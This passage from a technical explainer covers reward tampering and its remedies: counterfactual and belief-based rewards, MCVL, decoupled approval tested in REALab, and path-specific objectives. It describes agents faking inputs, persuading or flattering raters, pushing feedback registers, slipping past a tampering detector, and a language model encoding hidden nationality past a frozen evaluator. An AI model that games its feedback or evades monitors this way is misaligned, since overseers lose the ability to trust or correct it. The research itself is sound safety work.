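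Everitt and colleagues replace the counterfactual "nobody had switched the agent on" with one in which the agent follows a fixed safe policy, π_safe. To evaluate a plan, the agent predicts the states the plan would lead to, works out what the reward function would have become under π_safe, and scores the predicted states with that function. In the causal diagram, the arrow into the reward now comes from this counterfactual reward function instead of the actual one, and the agent's actual actions don't affect the counterfactual function. In the gridworld, π_safe could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this would have produced a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Flipping the numbers on the board doesn't change that prediction. The agent can learn from experience how its reward function gets updated, so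 the designer doesn't have to specify how to interpret the user. The method assumes that the user would make corrections the same way under π_safe as in the actual world.

Both designs leave the agent with an incentive to obtain information. This is usually what designers want, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about their preferences. Uninfluenceable learning, as defined, stops the agent from steering the answer but still allows it to use unpleasant means to get the answer sooner.

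These agents may also ignore a correction. A direct learner ignores it if its model of the user wrongly treats the correction as uninformative. A counterfactual agent ignores it if the user would not have made the correction under π_safe. For example, the user might realize that the goal area is in the wrong place only when the first diamond arrives. If π_safe is to stand next to the user, no diamond would arrive and the user would not notice the mistake. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about its learning process, so that designers can replace the process if it causes trouble. This requires the designers to be watching, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

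### Faking the input

None of these remedies ensures that the reward function receives accurate information. In another version of the gridworld, the agent and its reward function share a camera that shows only four nearby squares. The reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can visit a special square to add a fake diamond to the view, like a picture taped to the lens. A standard agent covers all four squares of the view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area.

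Everitt and colleagues call this *input tampering*. Freezing the reward function does not prevent it, because the unchanged function still gives reward for every diamond in the picture. The path runs from the action to the camera's relation to the world, then to the observation, and then to the reward. An agent that navigates with the same camera has some reason to keep it clear, but it loses that reason if the reward function has a separate camera. Human rating usually works this way, since the rater reads an assistant's report while the assistant has other sources of information.

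A *history-based* reward addresses the problem by scoring the full record of actions and observations instead of the latest observation. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably does the task, there is always a history-based function that rewards only that sequence. In the gridworld, it would reward the agent for going one step up, moving right and stopping. Everitt and colleagues concede that this guarantee has little practical value, since anyone who could write such a function could more easily program the behaviour directly. A rater who sees an assistant's complete log can still catch some tampering, such as a final message that leaves out a failed restaurant booking. History-based rewards don't protect the reward function itself, because the old function can't penalize anything once the agent has replaced it.

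In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed scoring the state of the world that an agent infers using its own model. One of his examples has three hidden true-or-false variables that follow a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of a deviation at every step. The agent can observe two of them and earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its observations with any values, but then it couldn't notice deviations, so its guesses would get worse and its expected reward would fall. An agent that has learned how this environment works therefore leaves its observations alone. Hibbard argued from examples like this and did not prove the result for agents in general. He also noted that in a perfectly predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would not need further observations.

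In the camera gridworld, this idea gives a *belief-based* reward. The agent sees the real diamonds before it tapes anything to the lens, and it can clear the lens later by adding a fifth picture. Tracking where the real diamonds are therefore helps a model trained to predict future observations make better predictions, and a reward function that takes the model's beliefs as input can reward the agent for the real diamonds.

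However, the reward function has to decode the model's beliefs correctly. Suppose a model represents 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), but after retraining represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent therefore has an incentive to preserve its predictive model as well as its reward function, while a TI-ignoring agent does not.

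A similar problem arises when a person reads a network's internal activity before rating it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that if training shapes those internals, the path from the network to its rating runs through the person's interpretation of them. The network then has an incentive to make its internals misleading.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two problems. An agent may delude itself to score highly on a given utility function, which Hibbard wanted to prevent. An agent that is still learning its utility function can instead shift the evidence towards one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard's proposal does not remove this second incentive, which remains even when the agent's picture of the world is accurate.

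### When the user's own standards can change

So far we have treated the intended reward Θ* as a fixed fact about what the user wants. This is doubtful with human judges, because an agent's actions can change what people believe and therefore what they want from it. Changing a judge's beliefs in unintended ways is called *belief tampering*. Some designs that prevent tampering with the reward function still reward belief tampering.

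Suppose the agent in the original gridworld can talk to the user. A direct learner that is scored by whatever the user wants at each step can persuade the user that rocks are as good as diamonds. It would then receive a reward of 3 per step instead of 1. This would not be a learning error, because the user would really want the rocks by then. A designer could remove the incentive to persuade the user by defining the target as what the user wanted at the start, but this would also make the agent disregard every later change of mind, including the good ones.

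The TI-considering agent has a different reason to persuade the user. It starts out rewarded for rocks and would do worse by that reward if the user corrected it, so it gains by convincing the user that no correction is needed. The TI-ignoring agent gains nothing from this, because its objective includes neither the user's later beliefs nor the corrections they lead to. It could still change those beliefs by accident, and it would follow any resulting corrections.

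A counterfactual reward function also removes the incentive in principle, but the agent must predict what the user would have come to believe under π_safe. Getting data for this prediction may require exposing people to the kind of persuasion designers want to avoid. Designers must also choose a π_safe that informs the user without swaying them. Standing next to the user is enough in the gridworld, but in a conversation almost any reply gives the user some information, so there may be no obvious neutral policy.

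### Vetoing harmful updates

Most of this work is proofs and toy examples. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the principle of judging changes by one's current standards into a training method, MCVL, and tested it on seven tasks.

MCVL filters the experiences an agent learns from. It uses a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come. When an experience's reward differs noticeably from the prediction, MCVL trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the experience and one without it. It then simulates both copies and scores them with the current reward model and value function, which stay frozen during the comparison. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, MCVL discards the experience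 and resets the environment. Otherwise, it keeps the experience.

One task is a version of rocks and diamonds. The agent gets +1 per step for each diamond in the goal area and −1 for each rock, but a switch makes each rock appear to be worth +10. The agent first trained for 15,000 steps on a board without the switch. On the full board, MCVL trained each pair of copies for 7,500 steps before comparing them. The copies that had learned from the inflated reward went after rocks, which the evaluator still scored as bad, so MCVL rejected the experience.

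If the evaluator's score for each copy is within ε of the true return, its errors can shift the comparison by at most 2ε. MCVL is then guaranteed to reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never to reject one that would raise it by more than 2ε. But ε can be large. With the settings for most of the gridworlds, and assuming a perfect simulation, the proven bound on ε is about 15.7 times the reward model's largest error plus 0.21 times the value function's. A reward error of 0.1 per step could therefore let through a drop of about 3.1 in the true return. Opryshko and colleagues expect the effect to be smaller in practice, because the same evaluator scores both copies and many of its errors cancel.

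In tests on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each, ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards, while MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as the ordinary learner.

Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which did nearly as well. They froze the reward model after its initial training and let the agent keep learning from its predictions, much as RLHF often trains a policy against a fixed reward model. The resulting agent performed as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds. The veto added little in those tasks, which is good evidence for freezing the reward model where it is accurate after initial training.

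Freezing the reward model failed in a task where a shortcut crosses a punishment square. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the true reward always includes it. In nine of ten runs, the agent with the frozen model did worse than the worst run of the agent trained on the true reward. MCVL still did well. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model without changing it, until the model predicted a return far above anything achievable while the policy's true performance collapsed.

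Input tampering remained a problem even for MCVL. In a tomato-watering task, stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered. MCVL avoided the bucket only when Opryshko and colleagues gave it a simulator that tracked which tomatoes were actually watered. Hibbard's agent instead learns an accurate model of the world itself.

MCVL also needs initial training data free of reward hacking. In the one task where Opryshko and colleagues varied the amount of this data, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner when it had none. In the boat race, for example, it wouldn't stop an agent from circling for targets if the reward model had already learned to value them. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated evaluator can entrench bad preferences. An evaluator that had learned to value rocks would reject the experiences that teach an agent to prefer diamonds, just as the TI-considering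 agent avoids the user who would correct it.

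## Decoupled approval: asking about one action while taking another

A designer can freeze a reward function that is a piece of software, but can't freeze a person's judgement. If a person is to keep rating an agent throughout training, the designer needs another way to stop each action from influencing its own rating. In *decoupled approval*, proposed by Uesato and colleagues, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out the *taken action* and asks the rater about the *query action*, and training adjusts the policy only for the query action. Tampering can still inflate the rating, but the credit goes to whichever action the agent asked about.

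Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, illustrates the difficulty in the Alignment Newsletter with a personal assistant whose training program reads the user's satisfaction ratings from a file that the assistant could rewrite. An agent that judged plans by the user's present standards would first ask whether rewriting the file was a good idea. But it can't ask about everything, and a learning agent has to try some actions before it knows what they do. If it tries rewriting the file, ordinary training reads the rating afterward, when the file already records perfect satisfaction.

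### Feedback that an action can corrupt

Uesato and colleagues set the problem in a *corrupt-feedback Markov decision process*, a model that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, describe alongside a test platform of the same name. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The corrupt-feedback version adds a channel between the agent and its rater, and a way for that channel to go wrong. One step runs as follows:

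1. In state S_t, the agent takes action A_t and submits a query K_t.
2. The rater's true answer is D = δ(S_t, K_t).
3. The action turns S_t into S_{t+1}.
4. The agent receives D̃ = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D).

Here δ is the *feedback function*, which gives the answer the rater would send without interference, and c is the *corruption function*. The true answer depends on the state before the action, but the corruption depends on the state after it, so an action can influence its own rating. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent always asks about the action it takes (K_t = A_t), and the answer is a reward.

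The earlier model by Everitt and colleagues, with the robot in the shower, dealt mainly with corrupted rewards. In the newer model, the designer chooses what to ask for, such as a reward, a demonstration of the right action, or an opinion about an action the agent never takes. The designer uses the intended reward, which this model calls the true reward, only to evaluate the finished agent. For the personal assistant, Kumar and colleagues define the true reward by the preferences the user would ideally have had before any manipulation. The corruption is the difference between those preferences and the ones the user reports.

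In decoupled approval, the rater gives *approval*, which, like Hugh's ratings, already takes an action's expected later consequences into account. Training can therefore be *myopic*, meaning it adjusts each action using only the feedback on that action and ignores all later feedback. Uesato and colleagues require only that the rater give a higher number to the action the rater prefers, so the numbers need no meaning beyond that ranking.

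Myopic training alone prevents some tampering, because the agent gains nothing by crossing the room now to tamper later. But the agent can still gain from an action that immediately corrupts the rating of that same action.

### Asking before acting

A more obvious way to protect that rating is what Uesato and colleagues call *human-in-the-loop approval*. The agent describes a proposed action in words, and the supervisor scores the proposal before the agent acts. The supervisor could also block proposals that score too low. If an assistant proposed to rewrite the satisfaction file, it would get its score while the file was still intact.

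Uesato and colleagues present this scheme only to build intuition. They consider it impractical because the agent would have to wait for a person before every step. Decoupled approval lets the agent act immediately and the supervisor answer later. By then the supervisor may be looking at a corrupted file, but the action that corrupted it has no special connection to the one the supervisor was asked about.

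The version for *policy-gradient* methods differs from standard training in a single line. These methods directly adjust the policy's parameters θ, which in a neural network are its weights. The algorithm is:

1. Start with some parameters θ.
2. Observe the current state *s*.
3. Draw an action *a* and a query *k* independently from the policy π_θ(*s*).
4. Carry out *a*, which leads to a new state *s′*, and receive the possibly corrupted approval d̃ = c(*s′*, *k*, δ(*s*, *k*)).
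5. Change θ to θ + α d̃ ∇ log π_θ(*k* | *s*).
6. Return to line 2.

In line 5, α is a small number that sets the size of the change, and ∇ log π_θ(*k* | *s*) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make *k* more probable. A high score makes the query action more likely in future. The taken action *a* does not appear in that line, so it can influence the update only through the new state *s′*. If line 3 used the same draw for both, *k* = *a*, the result would be ordinary policy-gradient training on approval, which Uesato and colleagues use as their comparison.

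The rater in decoupled approval judges actions in the state the agent is actually in, unlike the household robot's owner, who could comment on any room. The rater's effort therefore goes mainly to situations that come up. In the terms of Farquhar and colleagues, who developed path-specific objectives, decoupled approval is a path-specific objective that uses a second action sampled from the agent's own policy as the baseline.

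### Why the corruption cancels

The proof needs an assumption about corruption, as the impossibility theorem of 2017 implies any such proof must. Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption is *additive* and *query-independent*:

c(*s′*, *k*, *d*) = *d* + c_{s′}

The new state adds a bonus to the answer. The size of the bonus can depend on what the agent did, but not on what it asked about. For example, pressing a button might add ten points to the next score, whichever action the agent asked about.

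The average update from line 5 is then

E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + c_{s′}) ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)]
= E[δ(*s*, *k*) ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] + E[c_{s′}] × E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)]
= E[δ(*s*, *k*) ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)]

The second line splits the corruption term into a product of two averages. This is legitimate because *s′* depends on the taken action, and the agent drew *k* independently of that action. The last factor is zero because probabilities always add up to 1, so a change that makes some queries more probable makes others less so by the same total amount:

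E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] = sum over *k* of π(*k* | *s*) × ∇π(*k* | *s*) / π(*k* | *s*) = ∇(sum over *k* of π(*k* | *s*)) = ∇1 = 0

The corruption drops out, so the average update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval. In ordinary training, *k* and *a* are the same draw, so the corruption varies with the query and the second line doesn't follow.

The result holds however large c_{s′} is, and the rater doesn't have to know which actions tamper. But it describes the average direction of each update, which doesn't guarantee where training ends up. For a policy that blends two fixed strategies, Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update never moves the blend towards the strategy with lower approval. They don't prove a similar guarantee for the final policy of a neural network, because its training can settle on a suboptimal solution.

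### Ten points for tampering

Their appendix contains a small example with two actions. Honest work earns an approval of 1 and tampering earns 0, but tampering adds 10 to the feedback. The agent can receive four scores:

| | Asks about honest work | Asks about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Does honest work | 1 | 0 |
| Tampers | 11 | 10 |

An agent in ordinary training asks for feedback on the action it has just taken, so it receives only the 1 and the 10 and learns to tamper.

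Now suppose the agent draws the two actions independently and chooses tampering with probability *p* each time. The average scores are

honest work: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 11 = 1 + 10*p*
tampering: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × 10 = 10*p*

Honest work scores 1 higher on average than tampering, whatever *p* is. If the agent tampers half the time, honest work averages 6 and tampering averages 5. Raising the bonus from 10 to 1,000 would raise both averages by the same amount and leave the gap at 1.

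Suppose instead that the bonus reaches only queries about tampering. Perhaps a flattering reply doesn't put the user in a good mood but persuades them that flattery is what a good assistant provides. An agent that tampers and asks about honest work now gets 1 instead of 11, and the averages become

honest work: 1
tampering: 10*p*

Tampering scores higher once *p* exceeds 0.1. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it can raise the feedback specifically for queries about that action. This weakness appeared earlier in Hugh's case, when flattery made him think better of flattery in particular.

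A tampering rate of 0.1 is a tipping point. If the agent starts out tampering 5% of the time, training pushes the rate down and the problem goes away, but if it starts at 20%, training pushes the rate up. A stronger effect lowers the tipping point, so a bonus of 100 would bring it down to 0.01.

Real tampering would probably lie somewhere between these two cases. If it adds B to the score of queries about tampering and *b* to the score of queries about honest work, honest work stays ahead as long as *p* × (B − *b*) is less than 1. The size of the corruption therefore matters much less than the difference between B and *b*. With B = 10 and *b* = 8, for example, tampering comes out ahead only if the agent already tampers more than half the time.

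Corruption can also break the assumption without reversing the result. If tampering overwrites every score with a 10, honest work averages (1 − *p*) + 10*p* and tampering averages 10*p*. Honest work still scores higher, but only by 1 − *p*, so an agent that tampers nearly all the time gets almost no signal to stop.

Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption "too strong to hold in many real-world settings". They suggest that a weaker guarantee might hold if the agent is sufficiently unlikely to choose a self-aggrandizing action at any step, and leave the proof to future work. The example is consistent with this, but it also shows that how unlikely the action must be depends on the strength of the influence. A designer would have to know that strength, and nobody has measured it yet.

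Lasting influence creates a further problem. In the calculation above, *p* is the chance that the agent tampers in the same step as the query. But if one flattering reply permanently changes the user's standards, every later query goes to a changed user, and the relevant *p* is close to 1 even if the agent never flatters again. An even bonus of 10 would still do no harm, since the scores would be 11 and 10, but an uneven one would give 1 and 10, reversing the ranking. Asking before acting would not help, because the next proposal would go to the same changed user.

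### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning to estimate approval instead of reward. Drawing the two actions independently is not enough in this case, because the policy changes as the estimates change during training. An agent whose policy favours tampering both tampers more and asks about tampering more.

Take the example with the even bonus of 10, and suppose the agent spends half of training in a phase where it chooses tampering with probability 0.9, and half in a phase where that probability is 0.1. The average scores are:

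| | Phase with *p* = 0.9 | Phase with *p* = 0.1 | Average over all queries | Average with equal weight for each phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Tampering | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 5 |

Honest work scores 1 higher than tampering in both phases. But 90% of the queries about tampering fall in the phase when scores are inflated, compared with 10% of the queries about honest work. An agent that averages its scores for each action therefore rates tampering far higher. Uesato and colleagues call this *confounding* because the policy is a common cause of the action and the query. The two become correlated during training, even though the agent draws them independently at each step.

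They fix this with an *importance-sampling correction*, which divides each update by the probability of the query. Rare queries then count for more, so the phases get equal weight. They prove that, with this correction, the differences between the agent's estimates converge to the true differences in approval, again for additive and query-independent corruption. The policy-gradient rule needs no extra step, because ∇ log π(*k* | *s*) already divides by π(*k* | *s*).

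They ran each method 100 times on the two-action example with random starting estimates, and counted the runs in which the agent preferred honest work more than 80% of the time. Corrected Q-learning met this threshold in 98% of runs, the uncorrected version in 15%, and Q-learning without decoupling in none. The decoupled policy gradient met it in 95%, and failed when the starting values were so unfavourable that the agent hardly ever tried honest work.

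A broader check used 1,000 small generated decision processes, each with ten states and four actions, in which the corruption was larger than the rewards. The decoupled policy gradient reached at least 80% of the approver's performance in all 1,000, while the version that received approval feedback on the actions it took reached that level in 35%.

### Apples, blocks and a locked door

These tests follow the theory closely, so their success is unsurprising. The harder test, also from 2020, used neural networks in REALab, a platform of simulated 3D rooms. Ordinary simulators deliver rewards to the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. In REALab, all feedback passes through *registers*, which are objects in the room. The main kind consists of two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis is the number the agent receives. Pushing the *offset block*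 corrupts the next reading, while pushing the *base block* corrupts every reading from then on.

Kumar and colleagues intend the blocks as a crude model of a person. Pushing the offset block represents distorting one rating, and pushing the base block represents a more lasting change to the person's preferences.

In the main task, *Unlock Door*, the agent sees the room from its own position and collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple is worth 10 and lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first.

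In the experiment, the approver was a neural network rather than a person. Uesato and colleagues took it from an agent they had first trained with secure access to the true rewards. The approval for a queried action was the network's estimate of that action's value minus the average for all available actions. They did not design the approver to discourage tampering, which made the test stricter, since real raters may not recognize tampering when they see it. They counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent received ever differed by more than 10 from the number the approver had sent.

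| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure access to true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, uncorrected | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, corrected | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

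The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of the rate of accidental collisions. The decoupled policy gradient had the same rate.

However, approval training without decoupling already achieved most of the improvement over standard training. The two approval agents that asked about their own actions tampered in 26% and 18% of episodes, compared with 78% for the standard agent. They gathered apples as intended until their route brought them next to a register, then picked it up or threw it and went back to the apples. As expected from myopic training, they did not seek out registers. Decoupling removed what they still gained by tampering with registers they passed.

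Uesato and colleagues averaged each figure over two training runs, evaluated over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the standard agents, whose rates varied by 20 points across three runs. The drop from 18% to 6% is well above the 3-point variation, although two runs are not many. The difference in return between 13.4 and 13.7 is too small to be meaningful.

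Uesato and colleagues also tried a tampering detector. They trained a network on labelled examples to recognize tampering, subtracted a penalty from the reward when it did, and ended the episode if the estimated probability of tampering was above 50%. The detector caught every episode in which a previously unseen standard agent tampered. But when they trained a new agent against the detector, that agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, which went undetected in 46% of episodes. On the agent with secure rewards, the same detector lowered accidental tampering from 6% to 2%. A detector seems useful for reducing tampering that the agent has no incentive to pursue, but unreliable against an agent that earns more reward by evading it.

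In a second task, *Seek-Avoid*, Uesato and colleagues trained the approver to penalize tampering, using information about the true rewards that a real rater would lack. Every approval agent tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, while agents given standard training tampered in 68%. Decoupling made no visible difference when the approver already discouraged tampering, so the case for it depends on situations where the rater can't recognize tampering.

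REALab is a limited stand-in for a human rater. Its blocks can shift feedback by a constant amount or change the current reading, but Kumar and colleagues point out that they cannot permanently raise the feedback for particular actions only. REALab therefore largely lacked lasting self-aggrandizing effects, the most serious threat to decoupled approval. Uesato and colleagues say that REALab doesn't strictly satisfy their assumption, so the result does show some tolerance for milder violations.

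The tampering rates also depend on the layout of the environment. An agent could complete the tasks without noticing the registers, and when these were too far from the apples, it never discovered that it could move them, so the experimenters had to adjust the distance. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat REALab as a one-sided test, in which failure is a strong warning but success is inconclusive.

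### What the method asks of the rater

The rater does not have to detect tampering. As Shah observes in the Alignment Newsletter, when an assistant asks about rewriting the satisfaction file, the user only has to notice that this wouldn't help with anything they want, not that it would also corrupt the training data.

Decoupled approval requires a lot of its raters. The theory assumes that approval is accurate, meaning that the rater foresees consequences well enough for the best-rated action to be the best action. In REALab, the approver met this condition because it came from an agent that had already learned the task from the true rewards, but a designer who had such an agent would not need to train another.

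Raters find it harder to judge an action accurately when the agent never carries it out, because they have no result to look at and must imagine one. Uesato and colleagues expect this to be easier for large, meaningful actions, such as sending a robot to a location, than for commands to individual motors. But a large action also leaves more room for tampering within a single step. Myopic training cannot prevent such tampering, so large actions make decoupling necessary.

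The REALab approver scored each action on the assumption that an expert would take over afterwards. But an unskilled agent might do better with a safer action, because it would bungle the expert's follow-up. Ideally, the approver would judge each action by what this particular agent would go on to do, and revise those judgements as the agent improved. Uesato and colleagues think people may find this unnatural.

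Then there is noise, since corruption cancels only on average. In the two-action example, let the policy have a single parameter, the log-odds of tampering, and let the agent tamper half the time. With α = 1, the four possible updates to that parameter are:

| | Asks about honest work | Asks about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Does honest work | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tampers | −5.5 | +5 |

These updates average −0.25, a small push away from tampering, exactly as they would without corruption. But without corruption, each update would be either −0.5 or 0. Corruption makes their standard deviation about 15 times as large, so this simple version of the algorithm needs roughly 220 times as many steps to estimate the average with the same precision. Practical algorithms first subtract an estimate of the typical score, which reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it.

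The REALab agents trained for about 100 million steps. At one second per query, a person would need more than three years without a break to answer them all. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to other approval-based methods that learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Those methods did not decouple the query from the action, so it is unknown whether decoupled approval could learn from as little feedback.

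The agent still tampers while it is learning, because it learns from experience and takes tampering actions by chance. Decoupling only keeps training from reinforcing those actions. REALab undoes the damage by resetting the room after each episode, but Shah notes that in many realistic cases nothing would reset. If a single action can permanently rewrite the reward function, failing to reinforce that action doesn't undo the change. He is more hopeful about future systems that reason about an action before trying it, since removing the incentive might stop them from tampering even once.

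### No direct test on language models

No published experiment appears to apply decoupled approval itself to a language model. The nearest is a side experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on short-sighted training with far-sighted approval. A language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a second, frozen model decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Each rewrite's approval was the score of the resulting decision. The first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it.

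Farquhar and colleagues call this design conceptually related to decoupled approval, but its approval came from the consequences of the text being evaluated. Their result is a good reason not to score a query by carrying it out and observing the outcome. It doesn't show whether independent queries would protect a rater who judges them in advance.

For a chat assistant, such a test would also have to deal with a problem that REALab avoided. In REALab, a query was just a code for one of the available movements, and the code had no effect on the approver. But a rater has to read an assistant's reply to judge it. If the reply is persuasive enough to get 10 extra points from anyone who reads it, it gets them even when the assistant sent the user something else, and the scores are again 10 for tampering and 1 for honest work.

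## Path-specific objectives: counting only some effects of an action

Decoupled approval protects a rating by asking the rater about an action that the agent may never carry out. A *path-specific objective* scores the agent's own action but counts only some of its effects. For example, training could reward an assistant for the work its reply gets done, but not for putting the judge in a good mood. Farquhar and colleagues proposed these objectives as a general method in 2022, and argued that frozen reward functions, counterfactual reward functions and decoupled approval are special cases of it.

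### Delicate state

The designer starts by dividing the world into two parts. The *delicate state* is whatever is both *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few of us would want a company to specify which beliefs its software should reward, and software that gained by shifting them could do a lot of damage. The rest is the *robust state*, which the agent may use as a means to its ends. For a content recommender, this could include the bandwidth it consumes, because the company knows how it wants to price bandwidth.

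A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of its values, or we may not trust the designers to write down the right one. The designers may know the right reward but be unable to enforce it, because the agent can alter the mechanism that delivers it. The law may forbid the reward, for example because deliberately moving an asset's price can be market manipulation. Designers may also deliberately leave a state unrewarded to keep roles separate, much as we ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

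Leaving the delicate state out of the reward is not enough to remove the incentive to influence it, because that state can still affect something we do reward. Suppose we reward an assistant only for completed tasks, not for how the user feels about it. A user who trusts the assistant blindly may accept half-finished work as complete, so the assistant still gains by winning blind trust.

### Scoring an action along chosen paths

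In 2001 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a way to measure an effect along some causal paths and not others. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Doing so might affect test results directly, say because students can watch the lecture twice, and indirectly, because fewer students come to class. To isolate the effect through attendance, we ask what the results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance fell as though it were online. No real class is ever in that position, because it combines attendance from one possible world with everything else from another.

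Pearl's definition extends this to any set of arrows in a causal diagram. It compares an action *a* with a default action *ā*. Each variable responds to *a* along the selected arrows, and as if the action were *ā* along all the others. The *path-specific effect* of *a* is the difference between the resulting outcome and the outcome under *ā*.

Farquhar and colleagues turn this measurement into a training target. Let U be the total reward, π the policy that the agent expects to follow after the present action, and Z_ā the course that the delicate state would take after the default action. The two objectives are then

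ordinary: choose *a* to maximize the expected value of U_{π, a}
path-specific: choose *a* to maximize the expected value of U_{π, Z_ā, a}

The extra subscript means we calculate the reward for a world in which the agent does *a* but the delicate state develops as if the agent had done *ā*. Strictly, the path-specific effect also subtracts the reward for doing *ā*. That amount is the same for every *a*, so it doesn't change which action is best.

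Suppose an assistant can give Hugh an honest answer or a flattering one. His rating is the value of the completed task plus his mood, which is the delicate state. The default is to send nothing, which leaves his mood at 0.

| | Task value | Effect on mood | Ordinary reward | Reward with mood at its default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Flattering answer | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

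Flattery scores higher than honesty under ordinary reward, 5 to 3, but lower under the path-specific objective, 1 to 3. If the default were the flattering answer, Hugh's mood would be 4 in both rows and honesty would still score higher, 7 to 5. The choice of default doesn't change the ranking here because mood adds the same amount to every rating.

In a longer interaction, the objective must also exclude indirect routes. If a finished report cheers Hugh up the next day, the assistant has influenced his mood through the task. Farquhar and colleagues therefore remove every arrow from an action or the robust state into the later delicate state. No path then runs from the action through the delicate state to the reward, so by the path criterion the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. Carey adds that an agent with this objective cannot intend to influence that state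 either, since Ward and colleagues proved that intention requires the same kind of path.

### Three ways to choose the default

The designer has to say how the delicate state would develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

| Default | Delicate state in the scored world | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Whatever would follow if a trusted policy acted from now on | A trusted policy and a good simulator |
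| State baseline | Whatever a simple rule predicts from the present state | Knowledge of how the state tends to change |
| Fixed state | The same as now | A record of the present state |

A music recommender might treat a listener's taste as delicate. Under a policy baseline, it would score each song as if the listener's taste had developed from hearing random songs. A state baseline might assume that taste drifts at the usual rate for the listener's age, and a fixed state would use today's taste. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline to be the most principled and the other two to be heuristics for designers who can't simulate the whole system. A fixed state works best if the delicate state changes little.

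Any default the designer chooses must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly, because that would reopen the path through the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues also say that the default must not depend on the agent's current policy. Otherwise the target moves as the agent learns, and the usual proofs that training converges no longer apply.

### Barging past someone for an ice cream

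Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with a gridworld in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, and their position is the delicate state. The agent can push the person into the river, or take the long path and get a melted ice cream.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
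| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, person falls in the river | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. A penalty of 11 for barging would prevent this by lowering the total to −1. Farquhar and colleagues use that penalty to calculate a corrected score, which the agent never sees. In a real case with a subtle delicate state, nobody would know how to write the penalty.

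The path-specific agent is scored using a fixed state, in which the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so the short way never works. The agent takes the long way and earns 1, which is also its corrected score.

The objective makes barging useless but doesn't forbid it. With these rewards and no discount on later ones, barging and then taking the long way would also score 1 in the imagined world. A small penalty per step would break the tie. The objective gives the agent no incentive to push the person into the river or to keep them from falling in.

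Farquhar and colleagues also tested a clumsy agent that takes a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes barges by accident. When it does, the person ends up in the river, the fixed state becomes "in the river", and the agent takes the short way for a reward of 10. Its average reward was 1.43 and its average corrected score was 0.9. The gap of 0.53, divided by the penalty of 11, implies an accident in about one episode in twenty. An agent that still took the long way after an accident would have a corrected score of only about 0.5, because it would incur the penalty and also get a melted ice cream.

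Adapting to accidents is sensible here, but less welcome when the delicate state is a judge. Suppose an assistant accidentally flatters Hugh, and he comes to think that good assistants flatter. An objective that fixes the delicate state at its present value would then score the next reply by Hugh's new standards, so the assistant would follow them even though it had no incentive to change them.

### Do the earlier methods fit?

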